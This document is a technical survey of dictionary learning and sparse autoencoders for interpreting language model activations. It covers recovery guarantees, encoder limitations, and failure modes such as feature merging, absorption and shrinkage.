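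The proof allows up to about √d active atoms and requires order d² log² d activations. If the unknown constants are 1, that means about 28 atoms and 26 million activations for d = 768. Algorithms of this kind fail with high probability when the number of active atoms exceeds order √(d log d). *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm* and *An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm* (both 2016) reduced the required number of activations to order d log d for slightly modified versions of the algorithm.

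*Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) proves that square dictionaries are also unique without assuming random codes. Order d³/(d − k)² activations are enough if they are well spread over the spaces spanned by d − 1 atoms. When k is a fixed share of d, this is order d.

None of this carries over directly to an SAE with more atoms than dimensions, because the rows of X span at most d dimensions, too few to contain all K rows of Z.

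### Finding atoms from activations that share them

*New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) solved the problem for dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. Its method first finds which activations share an atom, which avoids having to guess D.

Suppose a random dictionary has 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, and each activation has four active atoms with coefficients of 1 or −1. The inner product of two activations is the sum of the inner products between their atoms, each multiplied by the two atoms' coefficients. If the activations share no atom, this sum is typically about 0.14 in absolute value, and it exceeds 0.5 for only about one pair in 2,000. If they share one atom, that atom adds 1 or −1 to the sum. The algorithm therefore links two activations if their inner product exceeds 0.5 in absolute value.

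A link doesn't show which atom the activations share. If u is linked to both v and w, it may share one atom with v and another with w. To find out, the algorithm counts the activations that are linked to all three:

- If u, v and w share an atom, another activation is linked to all three whenever it contains that atom and none of their others. The probability of this is at least k/2K. In a sample of ten million, about 4,900 or more activations should be linked to all three.
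- If the three have no atom in common but each two of them share one, another activation must contain at least two of their atoms. The probability is at most k⁶/K³ + 9k³/K², which gives fewer than 350 activations.

The algorithm sets the threshold at a tenth of pk/K for p activations, or about 980 here. From a linked pair u and v, it collects every w that passes the test. If u and v share exactly one atom, the result is the set of all activations that contain that atom. If they share two atoms, the set is too large, and the algorithm deletes it when it finds a smaller set that contains both u and v.

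About 9,800 activations in the sample contain a given atom, some with a positive coefficient and some with a negative one. To separate them, the algorithm compares pairs that share no other atom. If the inner product of such a pair is positive, the two coefficients have the same sign. The algorithm then averages the activations with the same sign. The other atoms have random signs and mostly cancel, so the average points almost exactly along the shared atom. With about 4,900 activations, the error is about 0.025, or 1.4 degrees.

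The proof requires k to be at most a constant times the smaller of K^(2/5) and 1/(μ log d), where μ is the coherence. The first limit comes from comparing k/2K with k⁶/K³, and counting links to larger groups raises it to almost √K. Atoms may occur together more often than if they were independent, but only by a constant factor. The coefficients must have mean zero, vary independently once the support is fixed, and stay above a minimum size. The number of activations is of order

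(K²/k² + Kk²) log K

plus a term that grows slowly with the desired accuracy. With independent Gaussian noise, the number also grows in proportion to the noise variance divided by the square of the permitted error.

With 40 active atoms in 768 dimensions, the inner product of two unrelated activations would typically have size 1.4, which is more than a single shared atom contributes. The first step would then link activations almost at random. A ReLU SAE also has non-negative codes, which violate the mean-zero assumption. Arora and colleagues have a version that doesn't use random signs, but it requires k²μ < 0.5. A random dictionary of this size has a coherence of about 0.19, so it meets this condition only when k = 1.

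### Other algorithms with proofs

Agarwal and colleagues independently developed two algorithms for the same problem. As Arora and colleagues describe them, one requires coefficients that are independently 1 or −1. The other alternates between updating the codes and the dictionary, and converges to the true dictionary if it starts close enough. *More Algorithms for Provable Dictionary Learning* (2014) gives this work's limit as about d^(1/4) active atoms, or five for 768 dimensions. Arora and colleagues cite d^(1/6) for one of the two papers, which would allow three.

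Barak, Kelner and Steurer later allowed k to be almost proportional to d, under weaker assumptions about the codes. They use the sum-of-squares method, which solves a series of increasingly large semidefinite programmes. According to Arora and colleagues, it finds an approximate dictionary in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. In theory, the method can handle the sparsity of an SAE, but recovering a dictionary with thousands of atoms would take far too much computation.

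Real features may also occur together in patterns that no simple random model describes. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan (2018), in *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports*, allow most activations to have any k-sparse support, as long as a few have supports chosen uniformly at random. These few make the dictionary identifiable, and their algorithm finds it in polynomial time if the coherence is low. A user would still need a reason to believe that the data contain activations with random supports.

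### Local minima with noise and outliers

An SAE is trained by minimising a loss, not by clustering activations. *Dictionary Identification* (2009) distinguishes two questions about such losses: whether the true dictionary is a local minimum, and whether every local minimum is the true dictionary. At a local minimum, no small change to the dictionary lowers the loss, though a very different dictionary may have a lower loss.

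Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach answer a version of the first question for noisy data in *Sparse and spurious* (2014). They study the Lasso loss as a function of the dictionary, using the best code for each activation. Under a random model of sparse codes, they prove that this loss has a local minimum near the true dictionary with high probability, even with noise and some outliers that don't follow the model. The number of activations they need doesn't depend on how close the minimum is to the true dictionary.

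The main condition is that the dictionary has low cumulative coherence, which is the largest sum of absolute inner products between one atom and any k others. This is quick to compute from DᵀD. Guarantees of this type generally require it to be below 1, but it is about 4 for a random 768 × 4,096 dictionary with k = 40. The theorem only describes the loss near the true dictionary, so even if the condition holds, training from a random start may end in a different minimum.

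### Which assumptions a user can check

In the table below, D is the learned dictionary. Low coherence in D shows that the true dictionary also has low coherence only if the two are already known to be close. Applying Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem in reverse avoids this problem for the conditions on atoms and supports, but the user still has to assume the sparsity of the true codes, the number of true atoms and the size of the noise. Data can sometimes refute an assumption that they cannot confirm. For example, the predictable errors that Engels and colleagues found in SAEs are evidence against the assumption of independent Gaussian noise.

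| Assumption | Needed for | Checkable from |
|---|---|---|
| Low coherence or cumulative coherence | Clustering algorithm, local minimum | D, quickly |
| No two k-sparse codes give the same activation | Uniqueness without noise, codes under noise | D, but NP-hard in general |
| Atoms of any two chosen supports are independent | Dictionary uniqueness under noise | D, one pair of supports at a time |
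| Enough activations in total | All results | Data |
| The learned codes are k-sparse and fit every activation within η | Uniqueness under noise | Data, using D and the codes |
| The true codes have at most k non-zero entries | Uniqueness, clustering algorithm | Ground truth only |
| The true codes fit every activation within η | Uniqueness under noise | Ground truth only |
| The number of true atoms, or an upper limit on it | Uniqueness, square dictionaries | Ground truth only |
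| Enough activations on suitable true supports | Uniqueness | Ground truth only |
| Atoms occur together at nearly random rates, with random signs | Square and clustering algorithms | Ground truth only |
| Active coefficients have a minimum size | Clustering algorithm | Ground truth only |
| The noise is Gaussian and independent of the codes | Clustering algorithm under noise | Ground truth only, though data can refute it |

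## Sparse autoencoders and the limits of a one-pass encoder (2022 to 2026)

The algorithms that provably recover a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions either work only when a few atoms are active or take far too long to run on a language model. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are fast enough for language models, and researchers adopted them without a proof that they find the right atoms. Work since 2024 has shown that a one-pass encoder cannot compute every sparse code correctly, even with the right dictionary. Experiments with known features have only partly settled whether this limit or a wrong dictionary causes most of the errors.

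### From toy models to language models

In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial sparse features. The networks stored more features than they had dimensions, in overlapping directions, which made dictionary learning an obvious way to separate the features. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) recounts how the method spread. In 2023, groups led by Hoagy Cunningham and Trenton Bricken used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find interpretable atoms in language models. By 2024, researchers had trained an SAE with 16 million atoms on GPT-4 and extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet. The Gemma Scope project had also released SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 2 models.

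Researchers judged these SAEs by how closely x̂ matched x, how few atoms they used, and whether the atoms made sense to a person or another language model. In the automated version of the last test, a language model writes a short explanation of an atom based on the texts that activate it most strongly. A second copy of the model uses only this explanation to predict which of several new texts activate the atom.

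A high score shows that the explanation predicts when the atom is active, but the atom may not be one of the network's own features. An atom for "sidewalktree" would be easy to explain and predict, even if the network represented trees and sidewalks separately.

### Why one pass cannot recover every code

Unlike the Lasso, an SAE does most of its computation during training and then applies the same encoder to every activation. Statisticians call this amortised inference, and they call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for each activation.

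O'Neill and colleagues prove that the usual SAE encoder is not expressive enough. Suppose it returned the correct code for every combination of up to k atoms, with k ≥ 2 and no noise. Before applying σ, the encoder computes Wx = WDz. Let M = WD, so that Mᵢⱼ is the amount one unit of atom j adds to the encoder's pre-activation for atom i.

If atom i is active alone with a coefficient of 1, its number must be 1. If atom j is also active, the number for atom i must still be 1, so Mᵢⱼ = 0. The same holds for every pair, so M is the K × K identity matrix, which has rank K. But M is the product of a K × d matrix and a d × K matrix, so its rank is at most d. This is a contradiction when there are more atoms than dimensions.

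Adding an offset doesn't help, because it is the same in both cases and cancels. TopK and JumpReLU encoders also fail because they leave the values they keep unchanged.

The earlier example of red, green and blue atoms, which lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, shows how a one-pass encoder can fail. If at most two atoms are active, with positive coefficients, trying all three pairs is enough to find the only possible code. An encoder that uses the atoms as its weights is correct whenever a single colour is active. But if red has a coefficient of 1 and green 0.4, it computes 0.8 for red and −0.1 for green, so it underestimates red and misses green. No other weights can fix this, because the three atoms add up to zero, and so each row of M must too. If the encoder correctly outputs 1 for red on its own, the green and blue entries in red's row must add up to −1, so at least one of those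 colours lowers the output for red when it is active.

The theorem requires exact recovery of every sparse code, so it doesn't show how large the errors are or how often they occur. O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier papers proved positive results for ReLU autoencoders under weaker requirements. If the codes are random and the encoder starts close to the true dictionary, it can find the right support with high probability. The rank argument also doesn't apply to encoders with several layers or repeated steps.

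### How large the gap is in practice

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 atoms in eight dimensions, three active at a time. They used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches learned atoms to true ones and averages the correlations between their coefficients. An MCC of 1 means the codes are correct up to order, sign and scale. They compared the SAE with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds hidden layers to the encoder, and with methods that search for each activation's code separately.

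When the encoders were trained directly on the true codes, the widest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE, and the difference was slightly larger with 1,000 atoms in 200 dimensions. When they were given the true dictionary but not the codes, the MLPs scored nearly 10 per cent higher than the SAE, and a separate search for each activation scored highest. The SAE's encoder therefore loses accuracy even with the correct dictionary.

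In the realistic case, where each method had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, sparse coding (the alternating search for codes and atoms described earlier) scored over 10 per cent higher than the others on the codes. On the dictionary, both sparse coding and the MLP scored about 10 per cent higher than the SAE. Some of the difference in the codes may arise simply because a ReLU encoder cannot output negative values, whereas the true coefficients came from a normal distribution and about half were negative.

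*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a smaller gap for SAEs whose atoms are mostly zeros. In one setting, the supports from the trained encoder and orthogonal matching pursuit overlapped by about 82 per cent. Matching pursuit reduced the relative reconstruction error by only 0.024, and the paper attributes the reduction to refitting the coefficients by least squares.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on 768-dimensional activations from GPT-2 Small. GPT-4o explained 500 atoms from each dictionary and predicted their activity from the explanations. The median score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.83 for the MLP and about 0.6 for both the SAE and an iterative sparse coding method. The iterative method's low score is surprising if better inference leads to more interpretable atoms, though O'Neill and colleagues say the method's training was probably suboptimal.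 The MLP's lead is also unexplained. These scores measure how well a language model can describe an atom, and nobody knows which features GPT-2 uses.

### How many dimensions a linear readout needs

An encoder might still find the right support even if it gets the coefficients wrong. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, study how many dimensions this takes. Assuming linear representation (x = Dz), they ask when the features are also linearly accessible, which requires a probe vector bᵢ for each feature such that the inner product of bᵢ and x is within ε of the true coefficient. (In this context ε is the permitted error in a coefficient, since the activations contain no noise.)

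The inner product of the probe bᵢ with another feature's atom aⱼ is the interference that feature j causes in the reading of feature i. If up to k features are active, their interference can all add up in the same direction, so each inner product should be at most about ε/k. Random atoms achieve this in on the order of k² log K dimensions, with each atom serving as its own probe. Non-linear methods such as basis pursuit need only on the order of k log(K/k) dimensions.

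Garg and colleagues also prove that linear readouts can't do much better than k². The matrix of all inner products between probes and atoms has rank at most d and diagonal entries close to 1. If d is too small, such a matrix must have some off-diagonal entry larger than ε/k in absolute value. The same is true within every sufficiently large group of features, so interfering pairs are common. A theorem about graphs then implies that at least one feature suffers interference from 2k others. For at least k of these, the interference has the same sign, and activating those k together pushes the error above ε. The resulting lower limit is of order

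(k² / log k) × log(K/k)

For features that are either on or off, adding an offset and then applying an increasing function such as ReLU doesn't change this order. A ReLU encoder therefore has the same limit even if it only has to find the support. The result doesn't cover TopK, which compares the atoms' numbers with each other instead of applying a fixed threshold to each.

For a million features with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that non-linear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. They calculated both numbers from these formulas by setting the unknown constants to 1. In their simulations with random codes, however, non-linear recovery began to work at a constant of about 2, which would mean about 1,840 dimensions.

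The linear figure is less certain, because the proof of the lower limit requires ε to be above 2.2 for these values, while the coefficients are at most 1. However, the rank argument that limited the linear programming tests also works here. For an error below 0.5 and coefficients between −1 and 1, it gives

d ≥ K / (1 + (K − 1) / (4(k − 1)²))

or about 38,000 dimensions. A similar calculation for non-negative coefficients gives about 9,800. Both numbers are well above the 4,096 dimensions of a typical model, so the conclusion holds without guessing any constants. The published construction, on the other hand, would need over two million dimensions, which is more than one per feature.

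All these limits concern the worst combination of features. In a typical combination, much of the interference cancels. Suppose a million random atoms share 4,096 dimensions and 100 of them are active with coefficients of 1. A simple calculation shows that a linear readout with a threshold of 0.7 would find about 97 of the 100 and mistakenly flag about four inactive ones. Features with small coefficients would be much harder to detect.

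Garg and colleagues also explain why an SAE's encoder weights often differ from its atoms. A feature's probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' atoms, but it doesn't have to point in the same direction as its own feature's atom. The probe and that atom can even be almost perpendicular if the vectors are long enough. A mismatch between encoder and decoder weights is therefore not in itself a sign of error.

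### Combinations missing from the training data

A fixed encoder can also learn to rely on which features usually occur together. Suppose someone trains a linear probe to detect when red exceeds 0.5, using only mixtures of red with green and of green with blue. A probe that expresses every activation in terms of red and green classifies all these examples correctly. But r units of red plus b units of blue give the same vector as r − b units of red plus −b units of green. With r = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the probe computes a red value of 0.4 and misses that red exceeds 0.5. If r and b are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, it misses three quarters of the cases in which red exceeds 0.5. Barin-Pacela and colleagues analyse a similar arrangement of three atoms and show that all the probe's errors are misses.

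They then tested the problem at larger sizes, with 50 to 10,000 features, usually ten of them active. The coefficients were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the atoms were random and there was no noise. Whenever feature 1 was active, the other active features came from the first half of the list in the training data and from the second half in the test data. The classification task was to tell whether feature 1's coefficient exceeded 0.5.

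The main alternative to the SAE encoder was FISTA, a fast iterative solver for the Lasso. It usually starts with all coefficients at zero. Each iteration adjusts them together to reduce the reconstruction error, then shrinks them and sets the smallest to zero. Unlike matching pursuit, FISTA can drop an atom that it selected earlier.

With the true dictionary, FISTA reached an MCC of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on new ones, with a classification accuracy of about 97 per cent. So the new combinations were solvable, at least without noise. SAEs mostly reached an MCC between 0.2 and 0.5, even with more dimensions than FISTA needed.

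With 100 features, more training data didn't help the SAEs. As the sample grew from 100 to 100,000 activations, scores for the ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at about 0.35 to 0.45, while the JumpReLU SAE's score fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also used FISTA to train dictionaries, alternately updating the codes and the atoms. The score for this method, DL-FISTA, rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 with only 1,000 activations.

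A stronger encoder didn't solve the problem of new combinations either. In a small test with three features in two dimensions, adding a hidden layer of 256 units made the codes almost perfect for pairs of features seen in training. For the pair left out of training, the encoder still returned only combinations it had seen.

### Replacing the encoder of a trained SAE

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the encoder or the dictionary limited recovery by keeping each SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with FISTA, started either from zero or from the SAE's own code. The MCC was about 0.15 to 0.4 with the original encoder and with FISTA from either starting point, while DL-FISTA, which learned its own atoms, reached about 0.75 to 0.95. They conclude that the dictionary is the main limit.

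The learned atoms provide evidence for this conclusion. With 5,000 features, the average cosine similarity between learned and true atoms was only about 0.2 to 0.35, or angles of roughly 70 to 78 degrees. Correcting the atoms' lengths made no difference, because only their directions were wrong. The supports were also mostly wrong. The ReLU SAE activated about 120 atoms instead of ten, and only about one of them was correct. The TopK SAE activated the right number, but about 97 per cent of them were wrong.

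However, replacing the encoder did help somewhat. With the best sparsity penalty for the Lasso, FISTA raised the MCC of some SAEs with 5,000 features from about 0.25 to 0.4. FISTA with the true dictionary scored about 0.95, so the new encoder closed roughly a fifth of the gap to that score. An appendix reports consistent gains from FISTA, especially on new combinations, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that replacing the encoder makes no meaningful difference.

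TopK is another exception. With 100 features, its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and its MCC on new combinations was 0.87. But in the experiment on training data, also with 100 features, its MCC on familiar combinations was no more than about 0.45. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Encoder or dictionary

The swap tests a better encoder only after training. During training, the encoder's codes determine how each atom changes, so an inaccurate encoder can also produce a bad dictionary. This could be why DL-FISTA learned better atoms than the SAEs from the same data, and why the MLP in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment learned a better dictionary than the SAE. But DL-FISTA also uses a different training procedure, so comparing it with the SAEs doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

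Other results show that the encoder can't be the only cause. TopK SAEs also have a one-pass encoder, but they sometimes learn nearly correct atoms, both in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests and in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The clearest evidence comes from *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), which uses perpendicular features. A one-pass encoder can recover every code exactly when features are perpendicular, so there need not be an amortisation gap. SAEs still learned wrong atoms when the features were correlated and the SAE had to use fewer atoms than there were active features.

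A more powerful encoder can make the dictionary worse. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs that use matching pursuit as their encoder during and after training. As the overlap between features increased, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the true features less accurately. The paper concludes that the encoder used the overlap to improve the reconstruction without finding the right features.

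The evidence therefore suggests that the dictionary is a larger problem than the one-pass encoder, at least for the SAEs in these synthetic tests. The encoder adds errors and may make training harder, but replacing it doesn't reliably help the SAE learn the right atoms.

It is less clear why dictionary learning failed at larger sizes. DL-FISTA's MCC dropped to about 0.3 with 10,000 features, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues take as evidence that better algorithms are needed. But a shortage of data could explain much of the drop. They used only 5,000 training activations with ten active features each, so each feature appeared about five times on average, compared with about 500 times when there were 100 features. The experiment with more data covered only 100 features, so it did not test this explanation.

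### Classification with real activations

For real models, Barin-Pacela and colleagues couldn't compare the codes with the true ones, so they trained a linear classifier on each method's codes to label texts from eight datasets, including product reviews, news topics and programming languages. The Pythia-70M dictionary had 2,048 atoms and the Gemma-2-2B dictionary 16,384.

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M accuracy | Gemma-2-2B accuracy |
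|---|---|---|
| DL-FISTA codes | 92.38% | 95.79% |
| SAE codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |

DL-FISTA's advantage over raw activations was less than 0.2 percentage points in both models. On Gemma-2-2B, it beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 points, and raw activations on six. These results show that classical methods can run at this scale. *DB-KSVD* (2025) used another classical method to train dictionaries of up to 16,384 atoms on 2.6 million Gemma-2-2B activations.

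A method can support accurate classification without recovering the right features, because a classifier can combine information from many wrong atoms. Raw activations, with no decomposition, score almost as well as the best codes. In the synthetic tests with 10,000 features, a linear readout trained on the true coefficients reached an MCC of only 0.07, yet its output for feature 1 ranked a random positive example above a random negative one about 93 per cent of the time.

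The text datasets also contain no deliberately withheld combinations of features, so they can't be used to test whether DL-FISTA's advantage on new combinations carries over to language models.

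## Whether the training objective favours the true features (2024 to 2026)

The SAEs in the synthetic tests learned many wrong atoms, but they also had limited data and imperfect training. More data and better optimisation would help only if the true dictionary had the lowest loss. Theoretical work since 2024 therefore examines the population loss, the average loss over every activation the network could produce. Whether the true dictionary minimises this loss depends mostly on how many features are active at once and which tend to occur together.

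### Wrong dictionaries with a lower loss

In one example, two features have perpendicular directions, a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1), and each has a coefficient of 1 whenever it is active. Both are active in 80 per cent of activations, and each is active alone in 10 per cent. The SAE has two atoms and a penalty of λ = 0.2. With the true atoms, the best codes give a loss of 0.38 when both features are active and 0.19 when only one is, or 0.342 on average.

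Replacing a₂ in the dictionary with a₃ = (1, 1)/√2 lowers the loss to 0.273 when both features are active, because the code uses one coefficient of 1.31 instead of two of 0.9. The new dictionary reconstructs a₂ poorly when it occurs alone, with a loss of 0.631, but the average loss is only 0.300. This failure, in which one atom represents a combination of features, is called merging. A one-pass encoder can compute the best codes for both dictionaries, so the loss itself causes the merging here.

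Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe how broad features tend to split as SAEs get wider, so that an atom for "math" gives way to atoms for "algebra" and "geometry". Suppose that "math" always has a coefficient of 1 and occurs with either "algebra" or "geometry", which has a coefficient of 0.5, and that all three directions are perpendicular. With the true atoms, the coefficients for each activation add up to 1.5. An SAE could instead use one atom for math with algebra and another for math with geometry. Each activation then needs only one atom, with a coefficient of about 1.12, so the penalty is lower even though the SAE has no atom for "math".

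In absorption, the SAE keeps the broad atom but doesn't activate it on some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose a₁ represents "dog" and a₂ represents "border collie", which is active only when "dog" is. An SAE can use a₃ for border collies and a₁ for all other dogs. It then reproduces every activation exactly, and the coefficients on border collies add up to 1.41 instead of 2. The loss is lower than with the true atoms at any penalty weak enough for the SAE to use both true atoms. A TopK SAE limited to one atom per activation would also do better with a₃, since the true atoms would leave an error of length 1 on every border collie. But anyone who uses a₁ to detect dogs will miss the border collies.

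*Broken Latents*, a later post, recounts that Chanin and colleagues first noticed absorption in the Gemma Scope SAEs, and explains it by the same saving in active atoms. *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* sketches a proof for a simplified SAE whose encoder weights can differ from its atoms. The dog example requires this freedom because the encoder has to subtract the border collie component to switch a₁ off.

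Chanin and other co-authors later described hedging, which occurs when an SAE has too few atoms for a set of correlated features. Suppose a₁ is always active, a₂ is active half the time, and the SAE has one atom and no penalty. If the atom is a₁, the average squared error is 0.5. Tilting it 32 degrees towards a₂ reduces the error to 0.19, so the best single atom is a mixture that matches neither feature.

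*Sparse but Wrong* found similar mixtures when an SAE was allowed too few atoms per activation. It also proposes a method for choosing the number of atoms. The method gave the correct number in toy models, and in language models it gave roughly the number at which classifiers based on a few atoms worked best. The paper concludes that most commonly used SAEs activate too few atoms, but the evidence from language models is indirect because nobody knows the true number.

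*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* derives several of these failures from the population loss. It studies how far the projection of the unreconstructed part onto a candidate direction exceeds a threshold set by the sparsity penalty. For an activation x, a single unit-length atom u and penalty weight λ, the best coefficient is u·x − λ/2 if this is positive, and using it lowers the loss by its square. If two features often occur together, a direction between them can therefore lower the average loss more than either feature does.

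In that analysis, merging and splitting follow directly from the loss. Absorption and differences between training runs arise because each atom the SAE selects changes what is left for the others to reconstruct. In the dog example, however, the absorbing dictionary also has the lower final loss, regardless of the order in which training finds the atoms.

The paper also separates recovering a feature's direction from recovering its activation pattern, meaning the set of inputs on which it is active. In the dog example, the atom a₁ has exactly the right direction for "dog" but is inactive on border collies. The atom a₃ is active on exactly the border collies but points 45 degrees away from a₂. According to the paper, the two kinds of recovery coincide only under special conditions, such as when a single feature dominates the inputs that activate an atom.

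### Shrinking and vanishing

SAEs can also underestimate feature activations or miss features entirely. *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* is an early account of how an ℓ₁ penalty shrinks activations.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that features can shrink even when the loss has no penalty term. The paper analyses an SAE with no offsets and with tied weights, where the encoder uses the atoms as its weights. It assumes that the features have non-negative coefficients and are active independently, with equal probability. The main theorem states that the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction loss if overlapping features form opposite pairs or polygons, but the codes can still be wrong.

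In one of their examples, the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with coefficients of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The encoder returns coefficients of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which reconstruct the activation perfectly. But the second feature has shrunk to a fifth of its true value and the third has vanished, so the weakest feature now appears to be the strongest.

The second and third atoms point in opposite directions, so their contributions largely cancel and the activation contains only the difference between their coefficients. No encoder could do better here. The classical uniqueness conditions exclude parallel atoms for this reason, so the example shows a loss of information in the network's activation more than a fault in the SAE's objective.

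Their example of vanishing uses three atoms at 120 degrees to each other, with coefficients of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Equal amounts of the three atoms cancel, so subtracting 0.3 from each coefficient gives a sparser code for the same activation: 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The encoder does not recover this code either, and the reconstruction error is half the activation's length.

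This error also reveals a problem with the theorem. An SAE with the four atoms (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) reconstructs every point in the plane exactly, so its loss is zero, whereas the loss of the true triangle is positive whenever features in general position occur together. The theorem allows the SAE to have more atoms than there are features, so as stated it cannot hold for the triangle. The true dictionary isn't a minimum of the loss in this case, which strengthens the paper's negative conclusion.

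Cui and colleagues also show that if the features are so sparse that practically no activation contains more than one, the true dictionary minimises the loss and the encoder returns the correct codes. The result requires the inner product of any two atoms to be zero or negative, because otherwise a single active feature would also activate other atoms.

That condition rules out most dictionaries of interest. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can have pairwise inner products of zero or less, so 768 dimensions allow at most 1,536 features. The paper's simulation has 200 features in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40. Even so, the SAEs behaved roughly as the theory predicts, with fewer features activating the same atom as the features became sparser.

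Cui and colleagues change the loss to improve recovery when features are less sparse. When the SAE has the true dictionary D, its reconstruction error is D(z − ẑ), where z is the true code and ẑ is the SAE's code. The loss can therefore be small even when z − ẑ is large. Their reweighted SAE gives more weight in the loss to dimensions of the activation that seem to contain fewer overlapping features. They use variance as an indicator because they expect it to be higher in those dimensions.

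Reweighting brought the codes closer to the true ones in simulations where the features were less sparse. On Pythia-160M, it raised automated interpretability scores by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the model's 12 layers, but a merged atom can also score well on this measure. Reweighting doesn't help in the example with opposite atoms, because D maps the code error (0, 0.8, 0.8) to zero, so the loss stays at zero whatever the weights.

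### Zero loss with the wrong atoms

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to encoders whose weights can differ from the atoms. Its framework also covers transcoders, which predict the output of part of a network from its input, and crosscoders, which reconstruct several layers together. The paper shows that an SAE can reach zero loss without recovering any true feature.

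For example, suppose the true features are the four atoms along the axes of the plane, and only one is active at a time. A tied ReLU SAE with these atoms has zero loss, but so does one with all four atoms rotated by 45 degrees. This second solution contradicts a theorem by Cui and colleagues that the solution is unique under their extreme sparsity condition. The rotated atoms need two coefficients of 0.71 for each activation instead of one coefficient of 1, so an ℓ₁ penalty would favour the true atoms here, although it favours the wrong ones in the merging example.

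Tang and colleagues simplify the loss by considering each feature separately, assuming that at most one feature is active on average. If the average is m, the simplified loss differs from the full loss by at most m² times the largest squared error on any activation. At m = 1 this bound adds no information, because the loss can never exceed the largest squared error. The approximation is informative only if most activations contain no feature.

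For the simplified loss, they prove that many wrong solutions are partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower the loss as long as each atom keeps responding to the same features. In their example, one atom responds equally to two perpendicular features and reconstructs each as (0.5, 0.5), while a second atom never activates. Training can stall there because the inactive atom receives no gradient. Absorption can also produce partial minima, such as when one atom responds to border collies and another to all other dog breeds. They do not prove that training reaches these solutions or that their loss is lower than the true dictionary's.

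Restarting inactive atoms is a common remedy. Tang and colleagues tested it on an SAE with 131,072 atoms for Llama 3.1 8B and found that it lowered the final loss, which fits the theory.

They also built the Linear Representation Bench, a synthetic test with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions. About ten features are active at once, which is well outside the range their approximation covers. They counted a feature as recovered if some row of the encoder's weight matrix pointed within about 18 degrees of it. With 16,000 atoms, TopK SAEs and two related designs recovered 84 to 85 per cent of the features, crosscoders 56 per cent and transcoders 24 per cent. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none.

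TopK's success shows that features can be recovered even when several are active at once, at least when there are only slightly more features than dimensions. The other two designs may have done better than their zero scores suggest, because the test compares encoder weights with the true atoms. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng showed that a good probe for a feature need not point in the same direction as its atom.

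As a remedy, Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that pulls a few atoms and their encoder weights towards known feature directions. On the benchmark, anchoring improved recovery of the other features by 2.7 to 4.6 percentage points for TopK and the two related designs, and by less than 2 points for transcoders and crosscoders.

For an image model, Tang and colleagues used the average activation of each image class in place of true features. Anchoring 30 classes raised the share of recovered class averages from zero to 24 per cent. This is weaker evidence, because the averages may share a large component, and pulling atoms towards some averages would then bring them closer to others. The method also requires the user to know some correct features in advance, and a wrong anchor would build an error into the dictionary.

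### Bias adaptation

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) control how often each atom is active, in addition to using the loss. In their experiments with synthetic data, an atom reliably learned an individual feature when its activation frequency was close to that feature's. They call this neuron resonance.

Their algorithm, bias adaptation, repeats two steps:

1. Update the tied weights by gradient descent on the reconstruction loss, without changing the atoms' individual offsets (biases).
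2. Measure how often each atom was active in a recent sample. If it exceeded a target frequency p, lower its bias, and if it was almost never active, raise its bias.

A lower bias prevents an atom from responding to small overlaps with other features, so this approach can handle dictionaries with some positive inner products, unlike the theorem by Cui and colleagues.

For the proof, Chen and colleagues assume that the n feature directions are random Gaussian vectors and that each activation contains exactly s features, chosen uniformly at random, with equal coefficients. They also assume that s stays constant as n grows. Under further technical conditions, they prove that with high probability every feature is closely aligned with at least one atom after a constant number of training steps.

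If each feature is active in a share f of activations and s is large, the target frequency p has to lie between f and the smaller of √f and df, ignoring logarithmic factors. If d is 4,096, for example, atoms that are active in 0.01 to 1 per cent of activations could learn a feature that occurs once in 10,000 activations. The range is narrower when there are more than about d² features. Chen and colleagues expect real models to have that many, but for d = 4,096 that would mean more than about 17 million features.

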